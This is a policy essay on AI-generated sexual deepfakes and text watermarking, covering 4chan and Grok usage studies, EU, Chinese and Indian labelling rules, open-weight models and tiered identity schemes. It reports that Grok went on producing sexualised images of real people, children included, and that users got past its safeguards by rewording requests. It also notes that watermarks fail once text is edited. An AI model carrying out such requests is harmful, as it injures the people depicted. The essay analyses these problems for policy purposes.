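*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), a study of 4chan's Adult Requests board in early 2026, found that members had shared 1,451 sexual AI models, nearly all through a single archive. Of the models shared through the archive, 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once but were still downloadable. The archive mostly links to files that other companies host, so those companies could still cut off access, but they would have to do so repeatedly and probably together.

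Only 935 of the models that Wang and colleagues found were meant to imitate real people, compared with 35,000 such models before the ban. But they searched for models that openly advertised a harmful purpose, so they would have missed copies with meaningless names. The low number may mean that models imitating real people became scarcer, or only that their owners learned to hide them.

General-purpose tools can also make a model of a particular person unnecessary. According to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026), a European watchdog reported in July 2026 that seven of the nine leading image tools it tested on Hugging Face would undress a woman when plainly asked. A ban on models of named people does not restrict a tool that can work from any photograph.

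### Grok on X

Making and posting a fake with Grok became easier before it became harder. In December 2025, xAI let X users edit pictures by replying to them, which cut the process from four steps to one. In the nine days before the surge, Grok produced 311,762 images. In the nine days from December 31 to January 8, it produced over 4.4 million, about 14 times as many.

Those figures cover all images, including harmless ones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

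The surge is probably the best evidence in any of these cases that friction had been deterring people. Apps for undressing people in photographs already existed, some charging as little as six cents an image, but most of the people who used Grok this way probably hadn't been using them the week before. Many had presumably never looked for such an app, and were willing to make these images with a one-line reply but not through an unfamiliar website.

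Besides making these images easier to create, Grok posted them publicly, so each one gave other users the idea and offered the requester an audience. Some of the 4.4 million images must have come from people joining a craze that would have faded somewhat even if X had done nothing. This makes it hard to judge how much effect the later restrictions had.

On January 9, X limited image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced technical limits meant to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. The paywall did not cover every way of reaching the same image tool, and subscribers could carry on as before. An audit of 43 incidents, which Fontana and colleagues cite, found that users got past the safeguards by rewording their requests. The auditors argued that the paywall had turned the feature into a source of income without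 dealing with the risk.

Of these restrictions, the paywall also came closest to tying an output to a person, because a subscriber leaves a payment record as well as a public post. Fontana and colleagues found 839 users in their sample who requested sexual fakes in February and March 2026. If X enforced the rule as announced, all of them were paying customers. They apparently either thought nobody would act on the record or didn't care.

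### How much remained after the limits

Fontana and colleagues examined 50,041 public conversations in which Grok had made an image. A vision model flagged 2,643 as possible sexual fakes of real people, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, the roughly 3% mentioned earlier. The daily share varied, with one peak slightly above 6%, but such images appeared throughout the five weeks. More than half of the confirmed requests asked for a sexualised outfit, and 42% asked Grok to remove clothing or expose more of the body. Grok was therefore still carrying out requests that the January limits should have blocked.

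This 3% isn't comparable with the estimate of 3 million sexualised images in January, so it isn't evidence that the limits nearly eliminated the problem. The January estimate counts sexualised images over 11 days, while the later one counts conversations in which a user explicitly asked for an intimate picture of a real person and got it. Fontana and colleagues collected nothing from before the limits and say they can't tell whether the share rose or fell. They also studied a sample, so the total number of such images in those weeks is unknown. In June 2026, people were still complaining that Grok hosted sexual fakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

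The remaining misuse was concentrated among repeat requesters. Four-fifths of the 839 requesters appeared only once in the sample, but the other 170 accounted for 56% of the cases, and nine of them made up 20%. If X had suspended those nine, a fifth of the confirmed cases might have disappeared, at least until their owners opened new accounts. X could have found the nine accounts without a watermark because their requests were public.

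Enforcement seems to have been the weak point. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier test in which researchers reported intimate images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those reported as copyright violations. The test predates Grok's image editing, but it suggests that a victim who could prove who had requested a picture might still have struggled to get X to act.

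### Where Grok's users may have gone

The study of Grok did not follow people who left X or stopped asking in public, and other sources only hint at whether they went elsewhere. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes Telegram groups whose members use Grok to make sexual fakes. These groups are a private alternative to Grok's public replies, but the paper doesn't say how many people joined them because of the January limits.

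Some people had been using Grok alongside other tools long before then. In the comments that Medeiros and colleagues collected in 2025, Grok accounted for 13% of mentions of particular models, slightly ahead of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. If Grok was restricted, these people would have needed almost no effort to go back to a tool they already knew.

Displaced users might also have gone to 4chan's Adult Requests board. Cui and colleagues recorded 80,366 posts there in the 41 days from January 27 to March 8, 2026, or about 13,700 a week. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's figures for the same board average around 10,000 a week over the previous year. People who had left Grok might account for some of the difference, but posting on the board had already been rising in 2025, and the two teams collected their data in different ways. Weekly counts from December to February,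 all collected the same way, would be more informative.

### Who makes the images on 4chan

Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 sexual fakes on the board, about a third of them videos. They used commercial detection software to estimate which model had made each one. Among fully generated images, 42% came from the Stable Diffusion family and 15% from Flux, another open-weight model. Among videos, 67% came from the open-weight model Wan. When people run these models themselves, no company sees their requests or can require a mark on the output.

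Cui and colleagues found 2,363 real photographs in which a tool had changed only the clothed parts, and excluded them from the comparison. Detection software often classifies such images as ordinary pictures and can't identify which model edited them. Commercial undressing services may have made many of them, so the estimates probably understate how much of the board's material comes from companies that could, in principle, identify their customers.

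Even with free tools available, most people who asked for a fake didn't get one. Of 16,876 requests, Cui and colleagues matched 3,814, or 23%, to a picture or video posted in the same thread. The true figure is probably higher, because their matching relied partly on comparing faces, which fails when a face is unclear. The rate was only slightly higher for requests about celebrities (25%) than for requests about other people (22%), which made up three-quarters of the total.

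Medeiros and colleagues found a much lower rate on their board, where only 62 of 17,702 requests for an image received one. They checked only the text of replies, so they would have missed an image that someone posted without replying to the request. People on that board also seem to focus more on sharing tools and results than on fulfilling requests. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that one community is more generous, but both rates suggest that many people want such images and can't make them or won't take the trouble.

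The tools are free and the instructions are easy to find, yet thousands of people would rather ask a stranger to make the images and wait. The effort of installing a model and learning to use it apparently deters them from making the images themselves. But an unanswered request doesn't show that the person gave up, because he may have asked again the next day or paid a commercial service a few cents.

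Supply depends heavily on a few people. Most posts on the board are anonymous, but Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who had each posted at least five fakes. These users produced 21% of the total, and the most active one produced 780. Requests peaked when that user opened a new thread, which suggests that a willing supplier also creates demand. Some suppliers advertised private commissions, and some asked for the target's name and relationship to the requester, details that make the picture more dangerous to her.

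Stopping such people might therefore reduce the number of fakes more than restricting casual users would. But a mark on a commercial service is least likely to affect them, because they run their own models. Others may also take their place, as 17 of the 61 had given other members practical advice on making fakes.

Restrictions on how people promote commercial services may have more effect. On Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned undressing apps, two-thirds of them with referral links that earned the poster free credits. In October 2025 the most mentioned app changed its terms to let it cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints. Some users recommended a different app instead, so part of the promotion may have moved. The change took away a reward that promoters could get only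 from that app, whereas a supplier on 4chan has his own copy of everything he needs.

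## Rival providers, open models and the cost to lawful users

Nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed in April 2023 said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival didn't. The Wall Street Journal reported the figure from internal documents, and the software developer Simon Willison (2024) thought this result largely explained why OpenAI had built a working watermark but not released it. OpenAI would lose customers by marking its text, and anyone determined to cheat could use a competitor's model.

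The survey probably overstates how many people would have left. Respondents learned from the question that a rival offered unmarked text, which many would otherwise never have known. The question also didn't separate people who wanted to deceive somebody from people who feared a false accusation, and 69% of the users expected cheating-detection technology to cause such accusations. In another survey that month, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one, so perhaps many people want other people's text to be detectable but not their own.

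Even a much smaller loss could discourage a company from marking. Suppose two equally good services have 10 million customers each, and if only one marks its text, a tenth of its customers move to the other. The service that marks would then have 9 million customers and its rival 11 million, while each would keep its 10 million if both marked or neither did. Each company therefore does better by not marking, whatever the other does, so neither will mark, even if both would be content for everybody to do it.

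A law that covers both companies removes this problem. It also makes switching harder for misusers, who have to find a service that ignores the law or run a model themselves. In the earlier model, the law raises the switching cost, s, but no higher than the effort of switching to the easiest unmarked alternative.

### How Claude's customers reacted

Anthropic's announcement of Claude's watermark in August 2026 partly tested the survey's prediction. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) reports that dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that Business Insider interviewed four of them. Anthropic said it had seen no overall increase in cancellations. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* suggests the protest may have been a blip, since people regularly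 claim on X to be leaving AI companies.

Anthropic made its statement within days of the announcement, and it covers only cancellations. It leaves out people who kept their subscriptions but used Claude less, which is what OpenAI had asked about in its survey, and people who decided not to sign up. Still, a mass departure would probably have been visible even that early.

Customers may also have stayed because the alternatives weren't much better. Google already watermarked most of the text its AI generated, according to Information Age, so someone who left Claude for Gemini might still have had a hidden mark in their text. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) says that many people were upset with Anthropic even though Google appeared to have been doing something similar. ChatGPT's text was still unmarked, but OpenAI had agreed to the same European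 rules.

The people who complained were customers, and nobody has established that they were misusing Claude. Some worried that clients or employers would misjudge work they had done with its help. Others admitted to Business Insider that they didn't want clients or teachers who expected human work to find out they had used it. The second group includes people the watermark is arguably meant to affect, but cheating students and fraudsters have little reason to announce that they are cancelling. The protest is therefore better evidence of the commercial risk of marking than of whether misuse moved elsewhere.

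### What the common rules require

The EU's marking duty took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems and on December 2 for those already on the market. Providers that don't comply risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). A company that expected marking to cost it a tenth of its revenue might prefer to pay the fine. But if its competitors have to mark their content too, it should lose far fewer customers by marking, so a modest fine may be enough to make it comply.

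The law leaves most details to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Information Age lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among those that agreed to the rules.

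The code requires providers to mark the origin of AI output, but not to tie that output to a user's identity. Images, audio and video normally need both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and very short text needs neither. The code encourages providers to record the name of the AI system, the company and the time, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. Logging is optional, and the code states that it creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts.

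Under one exception, a single mark is enough if a generative system is built into a physical product, works in a closed and mainly instructional setting, and effectively prevents its output from leaving. Low portability therefore partly substitutes for marking, apparently because content that stays inside the product is unlikely to deceive anyone outside it.

The code's approach to removal is fairly weak. Signatories must forbid customers from removing metadata marks, and must not offer or promote tools for circumventing them. But a ban in the terms of service binds only people who use that service, and the code acknowledges that signatories can't guarantee compliance downstream. For open-source systems, signatories need only mention the ban in the documentation.

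China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, go further. Services must put a visible label on many kinds of generated content and record its origin in the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a number for the item. No one may maliciously remove, alter, forge or hide these marks, or supply tools for doing so. The item number could help the provider find the request in its own records, though it doesn't name the requester.

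Article 9 of the measures lets a user ask for output without the visible label. The provider may agree if its user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling, and the provider must keep logs, including information about who received the content, for at least six months. The output is then easier to use elsewhere, but the user is easier to trace. This suits a designer who needs a clean picture for a client, but not a dissident who needs to stay anonymous. The logs also won't help investigators much if the misuse comes to light after the provider has deleted them.

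India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on February 20, 2026. Services that generate content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with an identifier for the tool that made it. They may not let users remove the label or the metadata. The identifier identifies the service rather than the user, but the service must warn users that it may disclose a violator's identity to a victim where the law allows.

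| | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin mark | Hidden watermark, plus metadata where possible | Visible label and metadata | Visible label, plus metadata where feasible |
| User named in the mark | No | No, but an item number may help the provider find the user | No |
| Logs | Optional | At least six months for output supplied without a visible label | No special duty for generated content |
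| Removing marks | Code signatories must ban removal of metadata in their terms | Illegal if malicious, as is supplying tools for it | Services may not enable it |
| Social platforms | Code encourages them to preserve metadata | Must check for marks and warn viewers | Large ones must ask uploaders, check and label |

None of these rules requires providers to put a user's identity in the output. A provider that did so voluntarily would still face the competitive problem that OpenAI's survey described, because its rivals could comply with origin marks alone.

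### The same rule in different places

Companies have also applied the European rule differently. Anthropic says it marks Claude's text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to certain regions. By December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that support the watermark, including several released before the law took effect.

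Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI chose to watermark ChatGPT's text by default only in the EU. Businesses that build on its models can turn the watermark on anywhere, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations and presents the company's phased approach as a response to them.

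An American who objects to Claude's watermark can switch to ChatGPT, get unmarked text of similar quality, and send it to readers in Europe. The EU rule makes switching harder for people who generate text in Europe, but it protects European readers less well because text crosses borders easily.

Marks are also harder to check for when each company uses its own. In *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, Hof (2026) imagines 100 companies offering the same open model, each with its own secret key. Someone checking a suspicious post would have to query all 100 detectors. If each detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written posts and their errors were independent, 63% of those posts would get at least one false match.

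The code requires signatories to make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027. They could do this by passing queries to the right detector, sharing a single detector, or adding a public marker to the content that shows which detector to use. Until then, people who want to check a text have to guess where it came from.

Most people can't check text yet. The code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts while the technology remains unreliable. Anthropic offers its detector to groups including regulators, the police, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and OpenAI approves applicants case by case. Scott Aaronson, who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle*).

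OpenAI's tests may explain why companies are cautious. With a target of 1% false positives, its detector recognised about 80% of marked psychology passages of 200 tokens and about 95% of those with 400. It did substantially worse on mathematics. Detection fell to 17% after somebody changed a quarter of the words, according to the title of Rijo's article. An honest author might easily revise a draft that much, so the lack of a mark is weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

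### Models that run at home

Running an open-weight model may be the easiest way to avoid every provider's rules. Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind.

These figures understate what someone loses by switching to a model they run at home. The strongest open models generally need far more computing power than a household has, so a home user must use a smaller one. Smaller models are still useful, though. Willison was experimenting with a 27-billion-parameter model on his laptop in November 2026. Someone writing a fake review or a short phishing message may not notice the difference in quality.

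The gap also matters less when a picture only has to be passable. Most of the sexual fakes on 4chan that Cui and colleagues could attribute to a model came from open-weight models, even though commercial ones were available. A stricter rule for commercial services changes nothing for people who have already learned to use an open-weight model.

A marking duty can work reasonably well when a company runs an open model for its customers, because the company has an address, a bank account and a business in the EU that it could lose. Someone running a model at home has no such business, and it is at best unclear whether they would count as a provider under the law. Even if they did, a regulator would have to find an unmarked text, work out that a machine had written it and then trace it to the computer it came from.

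The law could instead require developers to build the mark into the model. The first draft of the EU code suggested this for open-weight models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. The final version, which Slaughter and May dates to June 10, 2026, only encourages developers to do so. A built-in mark would reach casual users who run the model unmodified, but it wouldn't stop determined users or reach copies already downloaded.

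Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. A ban makes more sense here than marking, because labeling a picture as artificial does little for the person in it. The ban should put pressure on commercial undressing services, but enforcing it on home computers is about as hard as enforcing a marking duty there.

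### Whether social platforms show the marks

An origin mark doesn't help viewers if the platform removes it or doesn't show it. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, with its content credential attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people would look. Later that year Indicator, a publication about online deception, found that platforms had correctly labelled only about 30% of roughly 500 AI-generated test posts.

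Neither test measured how often viewers noticed a label or changed their behaviour because of it. Both predate the EU's marking duty and India's rules, so platforms may have improved since. But they suggest that marks had little chance to discourage misuse in 2025, because a hoaxer could usually expect the platform not to disclose them.

The European code does little about this beyond encouraging signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata. China and India require platforms to look for synthetic content and label it, which is closer to what is needed for a mark to reduce the value of a fake. Platforms also compete less directly over labels than AI providers do over watermarks. A user who dislikes ChatGPT's watermark can quickly switch tools, but someone who wants to reach an audience on YouTube has to post there.

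### What lawful users lose

People who need to stay anonymous have the most to lose. A woman who has left a violent partner might use a chatbot to help her write about him on a support forum. A civil servant might use one to disguise his writing style before reporting corruption. A per-user mark could identify them if an outsider learned to read it, an employee leaked the account list or a court ordered the provider to disclose that list.

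Neither can tell how well the provider will protect that link, so they may avoid the service. Providers hope for the same response from misusers. Honest people may even respond more strongly, because a frightened whistleblower probably thinks harder about being traced than someone making a fake on impulse.

South Korea's experience suggests that identity rules can burden lawful users with little benefit. The country required people to verify their identity before posting on major websites. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down for violating freedom of expression, and later research found no measurable reduction in online harm, according to Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025), in *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes*. The rule covered posts in general, and a person who makes a fake of a classmate may fear being identified more than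 someone who writes a rude comment. Still, the finding weakens the case that a link to a real name deters misuse by itself.

Origin marks burden honest users less, but they can still reveal AI help that nobody had to disclose. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that the EU's duty to label AI-generated text generally covers only text published to inform the public on certain matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if someone has genuinely reviewed the text and takes legal responsibility for it. An article written entirely by AI can therefore appear without a label if an editor has checked it. Yet Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, observes that Claude may leave a detectable mark on an email it only proofread.

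A journal that treated the watermark as a measure of how much the author had contributed would misjudge some papers. If a researcher writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the text will be fully marked even though every idea is hers. Light proofreading, unlike translation, may still go undetected. The text will also be unmarked if a native English speaker asks Claude for the ideas and writes them up himself.

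Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* warns that people may treat watermarks as a sign of wrongdoing, which would discourage these useful applications. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, make a similar argument about artists who paint over a generated sketch and newsrooms that use AI for transcripts or headlines. They argue that a label can't show how much work the person did or whether the result is true. They still think watermarks are well suited to finding bots and spam, where there is hardly any human contribution to misjudge.

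As a remedy, authors could describe how they used AI, roughly as Germani and Spitale propose. This would help an honest researcher explain a positive test but wouldn't help a reader catch someone who lies, so it would work better alongside a mark than in place of one.

Marks can also reduce the value of work made for clients. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a communications team that has Claude tidy up a press release, which stamps it with an AI signature. Subscription Insider lists coding, research, editing and translation among the uses customers were worried about. Nobody seems to have measured how much income these customers lost.

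Some of this loss would be justified. A freelancer who delivers Claude's text to a client who paid for human writing loses only what he gained by misleading her. If the client agreed to AI assistance, the mark shouldn't matter. The loss is unfair when the client never set a rule and then treats any sign of AI as proof of poor work. A sentence in the contract saying what AI help is allowed would prevent many of these disputes.

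For now, limited access to detectors protects such people, because ordinary clients can't test what they receive. Students have less protection, since educational organisations can apply to use Anthropic's detector. The limits also protect fraudsters, because their victims can't test what they are sent. If providers open their detectors to everyone, marks should deter more people and expose more fakes, but honest users will face more awkward questions.

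### Identity rules that scale with reach

Khachaturov and colleagues propose a compromise between anonymity for everyone and South Korea's approach. They want governments to require social platforms to sort accounts into three tiers by a score based on followers, views and shares.

| Tier | Typical account | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal diary or hobby group | None beyond ordinary rules, so the owner can use a pseudonym |
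| 2 | Niche influencer or local news page | The platform privately verifies a government identity document, and posts wait through a short cooling-off period |
| 3 | Celebrity or national media brand | Independent fact-checking and an origin mark before the platform promotes a post |

A single post that spreads far enough would move its author into a higher tier. The platform wouldn't publish anyone's name, and courts would decide when it had to disclose one.

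The main argument for this scheme is that a false post does more damage when more people see it, yet the law protects an anonymous account with ten million followers just as much as one with ten. Most people would never have to identify themselves. Collecting identities in advance would also make court orders more useful. British courts can already order a platform to identify a user, but the platform can't comply if it never knew who the user was.

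Khachaturov and colleagues cite Reddit as evidence that such rules can work. Its volunteer moderators tend to add stricter conditions as their communities grow. Small forums may ask new members for a reputation score of 50, while the largest often demand more than 1,000. One well-known forum privately checks the identity of people who offer to answer questions, even if they use a pseudonym. This suggests that users will accept some extra requirements in return for a larger audience. But a reputation score isn't an identity check, and the examples don't show that deception fell.

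The scheme would also miss some of the most personal kinds of misuse. A sexual fake of a classmate can ruin her life after 30 people have seen it, and a fraudster with a cloned voice needs to fool only one person, so both would stay in the first tier. The scheme is much better suited to political hoaxes, but even there it may act too late. An anonymous account can post one fake, reach a million people and disappear before the platform asks for a document.

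Someone planning a campaign could also spread it over hundreds of small accounts that each stay below the threshold. Khachaturov and colleagues acknowledge this kind of evasion and expect some users to move to less regulated sites. They propose that large markets such as the EU and the US make compliance a condition of doing business there. The same argument is made for a common marking rule, and it has the same limit, because a site that doesn't need those markets can ignore the condition.

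Whistleblowers pose a harder problem. A post that exposes a powerful company or a violent police force matters most when it spreads widely, which is when its author would have to hand over an identity document. Khachaturov and colleagues want encryption, access records and judicial oversight to protect that information. These safeguards depend on courts and a government that can be trusted, which people in the most danger often don't have. China already requires real names for certain accounts with more than 500,000 followers, and some users closed their accounts because they feared surveillance.

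An AI provider can't easily apply such tiers, because when it generates a picture it doesn't know how far the picture will spread. A platform can see how far a picture has spread, and could ask for the uploader's identity once a picture with an origin mark had reached a large audience. The picture would then not need to carry anyone's name. But the platform would learn only who uploaded the picture, and someone else may have made it.
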